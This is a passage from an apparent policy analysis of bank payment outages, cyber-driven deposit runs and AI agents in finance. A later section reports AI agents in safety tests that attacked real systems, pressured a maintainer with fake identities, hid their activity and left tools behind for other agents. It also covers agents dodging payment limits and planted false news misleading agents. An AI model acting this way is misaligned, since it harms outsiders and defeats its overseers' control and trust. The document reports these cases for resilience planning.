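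The impact fell sharply from the second week of March, as the Federal Reserve added to banks' reserves by buying assets and lending to the market. But the number of impaired banks kept rising until the end of the month. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that the early lending may have helped the largest banks most. Whether the danger appeared to be receding or spreading in this period depends on the measure used.

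### A real attack on a service provider

No outage has yet hit one of the five largest American banks in the way the model assumes. The closest real case is an attack on a technology company that connected more than 50 banks and other institutions to Fedwire. Kotidis and Schreft studied the attack using confidential data in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (2023), which withholds the company's name and the date and length of the attack. The company shut down its systems to limit the damage, and for several days its customers could not send payments in the usual way.

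The affected banks could still send some payments, because Fedwire also accepts them through a website, or by telephone at about three payments per call. Staff needed authorisation for these methods and had to prove their identity, and many were slow to switch. On a normal day 93% of the affected banks would have sent at least one payment, but only 74% did on the first day of the attack. The value of their payments was 72% lower than a week earlier. After allowing for other influences, Kotidis and Schreft estimated a fall of 46% relative to unaffected banks.

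The value of payments sent by the affected banks fell by an estimated 46%. These banks normally sent only 0.7% of Fedwire payments by value, so the estimated disruption was 0.32% of the total. Staff at the banks limited the fall by sending the largest payments first. The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening, and without the extra hours the fall would have been 51%. On the last day, the company restored service to some customers, which cut that day's disruption by 62%.

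As in the model, the affected banks went on receiving money, while the banks they normally paid received less and ran short. The affected banks' reserves rose by 16% relative to those of other banks. But the shortage did not spread as it does in the version of the model with hoarding. Small banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve, larger ones borrowed in the market, and the very largest used their own reserves. Many also caught up on their payments in the evening. Over the whole first day, the fall in what these banks sent was just short of statistical significance, so the shortage was probably not far from spreading further.

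The model leaves out almost all of these responses: manual payments, priority for large payments, longer hours and borrowing. It therefore probably overstates the damage from a short outage. The attack is weaker evidence about a large outage. Banks that send 0.7% of payments can borrow from the rest of the system fairly easily, but an outage at a bank that sends 10% could leave many others looking for loans on the same afternoon. In the *Journal of Finance* version of *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2025) also found that large banks performed better, so results from smaller ones may not carry over.

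### When the payment system itself fails

On 27 February 2025 the euro area's T2 system, which settles large payments between banks, was down for about ten hours. T2S, which settles securities trades, was down for about eight. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* attributes the outage to a hardware component in the storage system that failed together with its backup. Technicians first suspected the database and ran extra checks before switching to a second site. According to ESMA's *On the treatment of settlement fails with respect to the CSDR penalty* (2025), the trouble began at 08:07 and affected both services by 10:15, but service did not resume until after 18:00.

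The outage delayed payments for thousands of households and traders, according to Reuters' *New doubts over digital-euro plan after ECB outage* (2025). The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* reported that the delayed payments included salaries and welfare. The ECB's emergency arrangements carried some critical payments, but banks had difficulty delivering collateral because T2S was also down.

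Instant payments, a second route for payments, were less independent of T2 than they seemed. Banking Circle (2025), a bank that processes payments for other firms, told customers around midday that its T2 payments would be delayed but that instant payments were still going through. Two hours later it warned of problems with the instant payment system too. The ECB attributes that hour-long disruption to the T2 outage.

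The euro area had a similar outage in October 2020, when T2's predecessor was down for around 11 hours, according to Central Banking's *Eurozone’s RTGS system suffers major outage*. That time the backup failed to start, and staff did not finish the move to another region until about 22:30, as Finextra's *Target2 experiences total system failure Sepa payments delayed* reported.

The New York model does not fit this kind of failure. No bank could receive money through the system, so no bank trapped the reserves of others. The fault was also publicly known to lie with the ECB, so a missing payment did not suggest trouble at the bank that owed it. To model such an outage, a tester would have to stop payments in both directions and then follow the backlog when the system restarts. The outage also suggests that recovery times should allow for a wrong first diagnosis. This matters especially for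 AI agents, because staff may need hours to work out whether an agent has been hijacked, has misunderstood its instructions or is responding correctly to bad data.

### If payment agents stop at several banks

The main version of the model disrupts one bank at a time. If several banks use agents built on the same AI model, a tester has to remove the payments of all of them at once, because adding up the results of separate tests would miss banks that fall below their threshold only when the losses are combined. The bank in the earlier example, with $19 billion in reserves and a threshold of $16 billion, would stay above the threshold if it lost $2 billion of receipts from one disrupted bank, but would fall below it if it lost $2 billion from each of two.

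In one scenario, Eisenbach and colleagues used regulators' records to find the large and medium-sized banks that shared a provider of data and systems management, and assumed that all of them stopped sending payments. On average, 60% of banks by assets became impaired. A version for AI agents would need a similar list of which banks rely on which AI model, including through another company's software.

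The assumption that a hit bank sends nothing at all also needs to change. Agents may handle only some of a bank's payments, and staff can send others by hand. For each bank, a tester could estimate

missing payments = normal payments × share handled by agents × (1 − share of those that staff can send by hand).

If agents handle half of a bank's payments by value and staff can rescue 40% of those, 30% of its payments are missing. The attack on the service provider gives a rough guide to the share staff can rescue. On its first day, the affected banks still sent 28% of the previous week's value, or an estimated 54% after allowing for other influences. Staff might rescue less if hundreds of banks were telephoning Fedwire at once, or if a bank had cut its payments team after introducing agents.

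The model also needs a limit on borrowing. Banks got through the real attack partly because other banks had money to lend. A tester could let each bank lend only what it holds above its own threshold, and count any unmet demand for loans as a request to the central bank.

Finally, other banks may start hoarding sooner if agents manage their payment queues. These agents could react to a missing payment within seconds, and those built on the same model could react alike. A tester should try setting the trigger for hoarding well below the worst deficit of the year, such as at a half or a quarter of it, and use the same trigger for banks with similar agents. Experiments with agents that manage payment queues offer some evidence for choosing the trigger.

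### If payment agents send wrong payments

The model's central assumption is that a bank that cannot send payments builds up reserves, which it can use to pay what it owes once its systems return. Wrong payments reverse this. A bank whose agent sends $4 billion to the wrong recipient loses the reserves and still owes $4 billion to the right one. Other banks can limit the damage from an outage by refusing to pay a bank that cannot send, but refusing to pay a bank that is sending wrong payments would only make it run out of reserves sooner.

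The unintended recipient has $4 billion more in its account and may have to give it back. If it is careful, it will leave the money alone while lawyers and payment staff establish whose it is. The model should therefore count only the reserves that a bank can safely use:

usable reserves = closing balance in the scenario − money the bank may have to return.

The closing balance has to include the wrong payments, which lower the sender's balance and raise the recipient's. Some of the money may never come back, so the tester should also compare possible losses with each bank's capital. Eisenbach and colleagues did a related calculation for payments that never arrive, and found that the missing sum was at least 37% of core capital at the worst-affected 5% of the impaired banks.

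The scenario also has to change its timing, because nobody may notice the wrong payments at first. It needs an opening phase in which the agents keep sending them, followed by an outage when the bank discovers the problem and stops the agents. The longer the opening phase lasts, the longer the outage is likely to be, because staff will have more records to check.

Some faulty payments, like those of the treasury agent described earlier, reach the right account late but before the close. They don't change anyone's closing balance, so the model would show no damage. A tester can solve this by checking each bank's lowest balance during the day, and the Fedwire data are detailed enough to do so.

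A fault that lasts for weeks would also distort the threshold. If agents make a bank's closing balance swing more widely, the standard deviation rises, the threshold falls, and the bank appears less vulnerable. Eisenbach and colleagues had the same problem with the turmoil of 2020, so they based the size of each bank's safety margin on the period before the turmoil. A tester could likewise use a period before the agents started work.

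## Modelling a run on deposits

The New York model counts the payments that a disrupted bank fails to send, and assumes that depositors leave their money where it is. Some would probably move it, and *Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) examines what might happen if they did. The paper focuses mainly on wholesale depositors, meaning companies, investment funds and other institutions with large balances, which can withdraw hundreds of millions of dollars with a single instruction.

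### How a run reaches a healthy bank

A cyber run begins with an attack that steals deposits, corrupts account records or locks customers out. A company that pays wages and suppliers from its account every day needs constant access to it. If hackers freeze the account on payday, the company cannot use it to pay its staff, even if the bank is solvent.

Suppose the attack hits Bank A. Depositors at Bank B then have two reasons to withdraw their money. First, they learn that an attack on Bank B is more likely than they thought, particularly if both banks use the same supplier. A company treasurer who put the risk at one in 10,000 yesterday might put it at one in 50 today, and moving the money costs almost nothing. Second, even a treasurer who is sure that Bank B is safe from attack has reason to leave before others do. If other large depositors withdraw because they fear a cash shortage, they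 could cause one, and anyone who waited would be unable to get their money out.

Something like this happened in 2008 among prime money market funds, which invest in companies' short-term debt and which investors treat much like cash. One fund lost money on debt issued by Lehman Brothers when the investment bank failed. Investors then pulled money out of prime funds in general, most of it from funds with no significant exposure to Lehman. At the peak, institutions withdrew more than 10% a day.

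Duffie and Younger expect a cyber run to be faster than an ordinary one. In an ordinary run, some depositors hesitate because they have a long relationship with the bank. Loyalty does less to slow clients who move money only to be sure they can access it, because they are not questioning the bank's creditworthiness.

If an attack takes down a bank's systems, its customers cannot withdraw their deposits, and the run may start at other banks. The attacked bank may face its own run when service returns, so a test should continue past that point.

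A run can also begin without any attack on a bank's systems. In 2014, depositors ran on FIB, Bulgaria's largest domestic bank, after fraudulent emails suggested that it was short of cash. People were already nervous because another bank was in trouble. An attacker could try the same trick on depositors' AI agents by planting false reports where the agents look for news. The compromised agents would belong to the customers, so the bank's security team would find no breach of the bank's own systems.

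### The liquidity coverage ratio and survival time

Regulators require large banks to prepare for runs by meeting the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR):

LCR = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflow over 30 days of stress.

The ratio must be at least 100%. High-quality liquid assets are reserves, government bonds and other securities that a bank can sell quickly at little loss. To calculate the outflow, the American rule described by Duffie and Younger assigns a withdrawal rate to each type of funding. It assumes that 3% of stable retail deposits leave within the 30 days. Wholesale deposits have a rate of 25% if they are "operational" balances, which customers use for things like payroll and settling trades, and 40% otherwise.

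Suppose a bank has $200 billion of stable retail deposits, $100 billion of operational deposits and $50 billion of other wholesale deposits. The assumed outflows are $6 billion, $25 billion and $20 billion respectively, or $51 billion in total. If the bank can count $6 billion of inflows under the rule, it needs $45 billion of liquid assets.

A bank can meet this requirement and still run out of money in an afternoon, because the 30-day total doesn't show how fast the money leaves. A tester can add a second measure:

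survival time = usable liquid assets ÷ outflow per hour.

Suppose a bank's usable liquid assets equal 25% of its deposits. If customers withdraw 25% of deposits evenly over 30 days, they take out about 0.035% each hour and the assets last the full 30 days. If they withdraw 5% an hour, the assets last five hours.

No large bank has lost deposits at 5% an hour, but Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lost them at about half that rate on 9 March 2023, the day before it failed. Customers withdrew $42 billion that day, which was about a quarter of its deposits, or roughly 2.5% an hour if spread over ten hours.

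### Twelve large banks in a cyber run

Duffie and Younger studied twelve American institutions, each with at least $250 billion of assets, using figures from the third quarter of 2018. Together they held more than $2.8 trillion of wholesale deposits. About $1.8 trillion of this was operational, and the four largest institutions held three-quarters of that. The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) treats operational deposits as more stable because customers need them for daily business. In a cyber run, the same need could make these customers the first to withdraw, so Duffie and Younger treated all wholesale deposits as at risk.

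They then set three withdrawal rates for an average "money-center" bank, their term for the largest general banks. Over 30 days, 24% of wholesale deposits leave in the mildest scenario, which follows the LCR, 50% in the "adverse" cyber run and 75% in the "severe" one. Most withdrawals come early in each scenario. The economists chose the two higher rates themselves because there has been no large cyber run to measure, and they call their assumptions about timing highly conjectural.

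The banks held enough liquid assets to cover 78% of their wholesale deposits, which is the main reason the results look reassuring:

| Type of asset | Share of wholesale deposits covered | When a sale brings in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 25% | Already cash |
| Government bonds and government-guaranteed mortgage securities | 37% | The next day |
| Other liquid assets, mostly other mortgage securities | 15% | Over about a week |

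The average money-center bank had ample cash in the first two scenarios and ran moderately short in the severe one. It could cover the shortfall by borrowing against its securities in the market or from the Federal Reserve. Duffie and Younger concluded that large banks could survive even a relatively extreme cyber run.

That conclusion is weaker for custody banks, which look after securities for investors. Their liquid assets covered only about 50% of wholesale deposits, so they could not meet withdrawals of 75% without further borrowing, whatever the timing. The calculation also assumes that selling securities does not lower their price, which is reasonable for one bank on a quiet day but less so if several banks sell at once.

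The calculation excludes retail deposits, which was sensible for human customers in 2019. But if AI agents managed household savings, the 3% rate could be badly wrong. In the example above, $6 billion of the $200 billion in retail deposits would leave under the rule. If agents moved 20% of those deposits, the bank would need to find $40 billion.

### Turning assets into cash before closing time

In a run that lasts hours, a bank can meet withdrawals only with cash it has or can raise that day. Withdrawals of 5% of wholesale deposits an hour would use up the average reserves of the twelve institutions in five hours. Custody banks, whose reserves covered 17% of those deposits, would run out in less than three and a half hours. They would still have bonds to sell, but sales that settle the next day would not raise cash in time.

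A bank can get cash the same day through a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which it hands over securities and promises to buy them back. This normally works well with government bonds. In a cyber run, though, lenders might refuse to lend against even the best collateral, because an attack could trap their cash at the borrowing bank. Duffie and Younger thought this was plausible in an extreme event but did not expect it, even in a severe run.

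The central bank is the remaining lender, and it can create as much money as is needed. In 1985 a software failure prevented the Bank of New York from delivering large quantities of securities as agreed, and the Federal Reserve lent it $23 billion. No attacker was involved, so this is a useful precedent for misbehaving agents.

Banks tend to treat the Fed's standing loan facility, the discount window, as a last resort, because borrowing from it costs more, requires collateral and may suggest that the bank is in trouble. Some firms cannot use it. The law prevents the Fed from giving emergency loans to an individual securities dealer and limits how much the dealer can get from a bank in the same group. The Fed can still set up a programme for many dealers in a wider crisis, as it did in 2008.

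Central banks also ordinarily lend only during set hours on business days. This was tolerable when large payments stopped at the same time as lending. Instant payment systems now run all night and all weekend, so depositors can move their money out while the bank cannot turn its bonds into reserves.

The invented bank from the first section has £92 billion of deposits and holds £20 billion in reserves and government bonds. Suppose £6 billion of that is reserves, and customers start withdrawing £0.3 billion an hour through instant payments at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The reserves would run out by 2 p.m. on Saturday, and the bank could not sell or borrow against its bonds until Monday morning. If it could use the full £20 billion immediately, the money would last until lunchtime on Monday.

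Instant payment systems usually cap the size of each payment, so large depositors would mostly have to wait for the wholesale system to reopen. Households would not, and theirs are the deposits that the LCR treats as the most stable. A tester should therefore calculate survival time for several starting hours, including a Friday evening, and count only the cash available before the reserves run out:

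usable liquid assets = reserves + same-day borrowing from the market + central-bank loans available in time.

For the last item, the tester needs to know which securities the bank has already pledged to the central bank, how much the central bank would lend against them, and when its lending desk is open.

### Why payments could still seize up

Even if every large bank survived, the payment system might stop working. A run drains the affected banks' reserves. These banks can overdraw their accounts at the Fed during the day but must repay by the close, which becomes difficult if deposits keep leaving. They may then hoard liquidity, and the resulting payment delays can continue long after technicians have dealt with the original attack.

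The concentration of payments in a few banks adds to the danger. In 2017, five banks originated more than 60% of payments on the Automated Clearing House, the American network that handles wage and bill payments. If customers could not reach their accounts at one of the five, or were afraid to use them, a large part of everyday commerce would slow down.

The effects of a run also depend on where the money goes. Frightened institutions might choose funds that hold only government debt. Duffie and Younger calculated that there were enough suitable securities, over $4.5 trillion, for such funds to absorb all $2.8 trillion of the wholesale deposits. But these funds have no account at the Fed and are not built to handle a company's daily payments. A company that moved its payroll money there would keep it safe but might be unable to pay its staff on time.

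Duffie and Younger proposed an "emergency payment node", a bank that would stay closed in normal times, hold only deposits at the Fed, and open during a crisis to carry payments between major institutions. It would be expensive to keep ready, and it could speed up a run by giving frightened depositors a very safe place to move their money. Duffie and Younger suggested paying no interest and limiting opening balances to discourage this.

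The New York model and a run model should be used together because a run can drain reserves from healthy banks while the disrupted bank is accumulating them. Some of the healthy banks may have been counting on payments from the disrupted bank to replace the reserves they lose.

### Who ran in March 2023

The best evidence on the speed of modern runs comes from the failures of SVB and Signature Bank in March 2023. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used confidential records of payments between banks to find out who else had suffered a run. They looked at the 663 banks that sent at least 30 Fedwire payments on an average day, and compared each bank's net receipts with its own normal pattern:

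z = (net receipts that day − average net receipts) ÷ standard deviation.

A bank had a run if z fell below −5 on any day from 9 to 14 March. A bank whose receipts and payments normally balance, with a standard deviation of $100 million, would have had to pay out over $500 million more than it received in a day. This threshold is much stricter than the two standard deviations in the New York outage model and is meant to exclude banks that merely had a busy day.

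Twenty-two banks met the criterion for a run, although only two failed. The runs were concentrated on Friday 10 March and Monday 13 March, and at some banks net outflows reached 10% of assets in one day. If deposits make up 80% of a bank's assets, an outflow of that size is 12.5% of deposits. At that pace, liquid assets equal to 25% of deposits would have lasted two days.

A small number of very large depositors accounted for most of the outflows. The value of payments leaving these banks rose much more than the number of payments, as one would expect if a few customers were sending very large sums. Flows through the Automated Clearing House, which ordinary households are more likely to use, hardly changed. On Sunday 12 March the authorities guaranteed all deposits at the two failed banks, and Cipriani and colleagues could not rule out that slower retail runs would have followed without the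 guarantee. Large depositors still ran on 19 banks the next day.

Weak banks were more likely to suffer a run, especially those with little capital or with large uninsured deposits held by a few customers. But many banks that were weaker on these measures had no run. Banks with publicly traded shares were also more likely to suffer one, which suggests that depositors were watching the share price and expected others to do the same. On the Friday, most of the withdrawals came after the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, announced SVB's failure.

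Most of the withdrawn money went to banks with more than $250 billion of assets. These banks could see from their incoming payments which banks were in trouble, and on the Monday they reduced payments to those banks while paying everyone else as usual. This resembles the liquidity hoarding in the outage model, except that the largest banks singled out the weak ones.

The surviving banks borrowed and kept their securities. All the run banks borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders, and some also borrowed heavily from the Fed. Most borrowed more than they had lost in deposits. By the end of June the average survivor had recovered its deposits relative to other banks, though only by paying much higher interest. The LCR implicitly treats securities as something to sell in a run, so a realistic test should instead measure how much a bank could borrow against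 them, and how quickly.

A longer history also suggests that banks can survive runs. Sanneh (2026), in *Bank runs historically not a 'death sentence' for banks*, reports that researchers at the New York Fed examined more than 3,000 runs and found that weak finances predicted failure better than panic did. Most of those banks had more time than a bank would have today, so the finding may be less reassuring for a run that lasts an afternoon.

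### The case that agents would speed up runs

Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, spoke to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 11 December 2025. He said that once AI systems spot a weakness at a bank, deposits will leave within seconds, according to Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs* (2025). He also argued that if many depositors relied on a few large models, they could all act alike. Banking Dive reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told the heads of the federal banking regulators on 4 June 2026 that agents could have brought down SVB in seconds. He also said, "I don't think that we are prepared".

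Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, set out the mechanism more carefully in Milan on 16 November. *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026) raises the same danger as the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, that agents doing what their owners want could move deposits on their own when they detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble. According to *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026), Barr warned of "runs that unfold in minutes", too fast for banks' usual cash management to cope or for regulators to intervene.

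Barr also said that major banks, which he did not name, were finding agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts. The banks could not confirm that the agents were genuine, that the customer had consented, or that the actions matched the customer's instructions, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) also reported. These incidents do not establish whether the customers had in fact consented, or how much money the agents could have moved.

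Some 87% of respondents to the 2026 survey for the Fed's *Financial Stability Report* cited AI as a risk to the financial system, but this is weaker support for the argument about agent-driven runs than it may appear. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists the respondents' worries as cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing AI profits. Barr himself added agent-driven runs, among other dangers.

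An agent could speed up a run by removing the time a person takes to hear the news, decide and log in, rather than by making payments faster. Cipriani and colleagues cite earlier research noting that electronic wire transfers have allowed large, fast runs since at least 1984, when depositors ran on Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank. The rush after the FDIC's announcement in 2023 suggests that the human delay matters, since many depositors were apparently waiting for a public signal. An agent could respond to the same announcement before most people had read it. Moving large sums still seems more likely to take minutes or a few hours than seconds, because a bank checks each payment for fraud and sanctions and may hold an unusual one.

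### Barriers and inertia

The main reply was an October article in the trade newspaper American Banker, *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026). It concluded that technical hurdles and depositor inertia would keep Meta's Muse, or any other agent, from sweeping consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon.

Agents face technical hurdles in moving deposits, since they need access to the account, permission to send money and another account to send it to. American banks have been restricting agents' access, as International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reported at the end of October, and several large ones do not let outside agents move money at all. But restrictions that depend on recognising an agent may not last. In Pape (2026), *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, two industry leaders said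 that banks had not designed their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. Banks may also come under pressure to give agents access if competitors do so first.

There is good evidence that depositors are slow to move their money. Retail depositors barely moved in March 2023, during a weekend of alarming headlines. Many households also leave money in low-interest accounts. The American average is about 0.1%, while other accounts pay 3% to 5%, according to the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, cited in 华尔街见闻's *“AI代理时代”的银行危机*. People who do not move their savings for an extra 4% a year may also be slow to move them on a rumour.

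AI agents are supposed to overcome the inertia that keeps customers from moving their deposits. Mukherjee (2026), in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money*, argued that banks can no longer count on easy profits from customers who do nothing. Inertia should still delay the change, because customers would have to set up an agent and trust it with their savings, but it offers the bank little protection once they have done so.

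The Apollo economist himself worried that agents seeking better rates would deprive banks of the cheap deposits they use to make loans. He called this a run, although it could take months and a bank could respond by paying more interest. It could still make a later panic worse, because the agents would already have permission to move money and accounts elsewhere to receive it, and few technical hurdles would remain.

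Deposit insurance also gives households a reason to leave their money where it is, since it protects them if the bank fails. But it does not give them access to a frozen account, so in a cyber run, a family with rent due tomorrow might have good reason to move money that is fully insured. Households' calm in March 2023, when people feared for banks' solvency, is therefore weaker evidence of how they would behave in a run that begins with an operational failure.

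The 2023 runs suggest looking first at company treasurers, although both sides have concentrated on consumers, which is understandable given the incidents with Muse. One corporate agent with authority over $500 million could matter more than 50,000 household agents with $10,000 each, and its owner would probably have far more money above the insurance limit than the households would.

### What data would settle it

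However fast agents are, they can withdraw only the money they control. Suppose the invented bank, with £92 billion of deposits, can use all £20 billion of its liquid assets at once. People withdraw 1% of the deposits they control each hour, while agents withdraw all of theirs immediately.

| Share of deposits that agents control | Leaves at once | Time until the bank runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £0 | 21.7 hours |
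| 2% | £1.8 billion | 20.1 hours |
| 10% | £9.2 billion | 13.0 hours |
| 20% | £18.4 billion | 2.2 hours |

Whether the agents take seconds or minutes hardly matters at 2%, but at about 22% they could empty the bank by themselves. The table leaves out an important effect, that people might withdraw faster when they heard that the agents had withdrawn.

The most useful figure would therefore be the value of deposits that agents can move without a person's approval. Each bank would need to report it separately for households and companies, and for insured and uninsured money. The surveys of agents at financial firms do not include such figures, as they cover what the firms' own agents may do. Banks would also have to identify agents reliably, which Barr's account suggests they cannot yet do. Surveying a sample of large corporate customers might be a quicker start, because a treasurer can say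 what the company's software is allowed to do.

How quickly deposits leave is easier to study once banks can label transfers made by agents. After a large fall in a bank's share price, an authority could compare how long accounts with agents and similar accounts without them took to send money away. People who adopt agents may already watch their money closely, so it would help to follow the same customers before and after adoption. Interest-rate changes would allow more frequent tests under milder conditions. However, an agent that moves money for an extra half a per cent of interest may react differently to signs that a bank is in trouble.

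The authority would also need to know whether agents act together, because the outflow in the table would halve if half of them left the deposits they manage in place. Experiments in which AI agents redeem shares in a simulated fund provide some early evidence on this. Agents might also make some runs less likely by spreading a company's cash across several banks in advance, so that more of it is insured, or by checking a false rumour that would have frightened a person.

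Until such data exist, a tester can try several values for the agents' share and find the lowest at which the bank fails before it can borrow. If that share is 20%, the authority probably has some time to improve its data. If a bank with a few very large depositors fails at 3%, a single corporate customer could bring the share to that level by giving its treasury agent more authority.

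## Writing a scenario in which AI agents cause the disruption

A sceptical bank could object that the cause of an outage makes no difference to a test of resilience. The test, like the ECB's in 2024, assumes that the bank's defences have failed. A seller waiting for £40 million needs the money whether a hacker, a broken disk or an AI agent is holding it up. A plan that works for only one cause is also a poor plan, because the next failure will probably have a different cause. And if the scenario tells a detailed story about an agent, managers may spend the exercise arguing that their agents could never do such a thing instead of working out how to recover.

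### When the cause matters

A scenario doesn't need to specify a cause if the system stops and stays stopped. But every test also makes assumptions about how many banks are affected, what still works and how anyone can tell that the incident is over. If the designer leaves out the cause, these assumptions tend to fit a hardware failure at one firm, which an engineer can repair and declare fixed.

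A broken disk normally affects only its owner, whereas correlated action by agents can disrupt several banks on the same morning.

An AI agent may also keep causing disruption while staff try to contain it because, unlike a broken disk, it can respond to what they do. For example, if a bank blocks a compromised agent from sending payments above £10 million, the agent may pursue the same goal by splitting the money into payments of £9 million. A recovery time based on hardware failures would therefore be too short for this scenario.

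The agent's actions look authorised, so staff have to judge its payments one by one, and the backlog grows for as long as the agent keeps running.

It is then hard to declare the incident over. The agent may misbehave again even after a trial run without problems, and it may have left changes behind, such as altered payee details or instructions in a file that other agents will read.

Finally, the tools for recovery may run on the same model as the agent that failed. In May, the Bank of England's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026) told firms to adopt automated, AI-enabled defences to keep up with AI-driven attacks. The advice is sensible, but if one model runs both the payment agent and the agent that checks payments, the checker may make the same mistake and approve the errors. Breeden has raised the possibility of requiring key firms to have completely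 separate systems to switch to.

A designer can check whether the cause matters by writing the scenario twice, once with an AI agent causing the disruption and once with a failed disk causing it. If the banks would give the same answers to both, the agent adds nothing to the test and the designer should leave it out.

### What AI agents did in tests

In July 2026, AI agents took harmful actions against real people during a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that evaluates advanced models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent went beyond its task on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer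 to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The model had 43 runs in total, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used, so stopping the first agent would not have removed everything it had set up. The activity started on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July through general security monitoring, and staff then stopped every run within an hour.

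The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. A bank would not set its treasury agent a hacking challenge, but it could easily set an impossible goal, such as keeping reserves above £1 billion on a day when customers withdraw far more than expected. AISI cannot yet estimate how likely this behaviour is outside such tests.

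Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations for AISI. The model often attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Models from other developers gave similar results. Bank staff who monitor an agent by reading its reasoning may therefore see a plausible excuse for an attack and miss the danger. Newer models have not all behaved better. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

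Detection can take much longer than three days. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a configuration error connected them to the internet. Anthropic did not find one January incident until August because its first search missed the relevant records. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as severe. This is only mildly reassuring, because a first scan found signs of internet access in just 9.2 million of those records (about 2%).

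### What attackers can do with agents

AISI has also measured how well models carry out cyber attacks when told to. One test simulates an attack on a company's network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model completed 22 steps. By May, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version was finishing the whole attack in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

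Developers can restrict access to a model that runs on their own computers, but they cannot withdraw one that people have already downloaded. AISI found that recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as restricted models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, attackers could download a model with cyber abilities close to the May model's sometime between September and December 2026. A simulated network is probably easier to attack than a bank with an alert security team, so these results are better evidence of what an attacker could attempt than of how often it would succeed.

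The attacks on South Korean financial firms this autumn are the best evidence from outside a laboratory. Over about five days in early October, attackers hit seven firms and exposed information on more than 67,000 people (Park, 2026, *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*). By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 firms, including four banks, and about 100,000 exposed records. They suspected AI agents but did not yet know whether one group was responsible (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

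The security company CrowdStrike traced a campaign against Korean financial firms to servers that held records of the attacker's AI sessions. The attacker had combined large language models with ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that searches computer systems for weaknesses and exploits them. CrowdStrike had only "moderate confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese speaker, probably after money, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026).

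Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team, said the AI had supplied skills that the attacker lacked. When an interviewer asked which parts of the work it had made possible, he answered "All of it". *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that he also blamed poor security in the systems that staff and loan brokers used. The attacker got in through these supporting systems, not the core banking platforms. The known harm was stolen personal data, not interrupted payments, and regulators found no evidence that account or card numbers were stolen.

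Further breaches followed at a securities firm, an asset manager, an insurer and a cryptocurrency exchange. Several of these companies said the intruders had not reached their core networks, according to ETNews' *Cyberattacks Spread From Banks to Securities, Insurance and Crypto Firms* (2026). In November, hackers broke into the system that South Korea's Financial Security Institute uses to assess firms' defences. The Korea Times' *Financial Security Institute reports data leak following hacking attack* (2026) reported that they may have taken what the firms had submitted about their own security. Nobody has said whether AI played a part in that breach. The breach suggests that a security assessor is a common target, because its files could show an attacker which firms are weakest, yet a list of banks' technology suppliers would miss it.

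### A shared fault with no attacker

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its security software, which crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers needed repair by hand, so the disruption lasted for days.

This is a good precedent for a fault in a widely used AI model. It shows that a trusted supplier can disable many firms at once with a routine change, and that withdrawing the change may not end the outage. The comparison is weaker on detection, because a crashed computer is obvious, while a faulty AI model may keep giving fluent answers and submitting payments.

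A fault in an AI model could affect every bank that uses it. According to Rodríguez Fernández, the three largest outside suppliers provided 44% of the third-party AI models used by British financial firms in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. The largest therefore supplied between about 15% and 44%. If those shares applied to twenty banks that each used one outside model for payments, roughly three to nine of them would depend on the largest supplier. This estimate is rough because the survey counted AI models of every kind and a bank may use several.

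### What officials have warned

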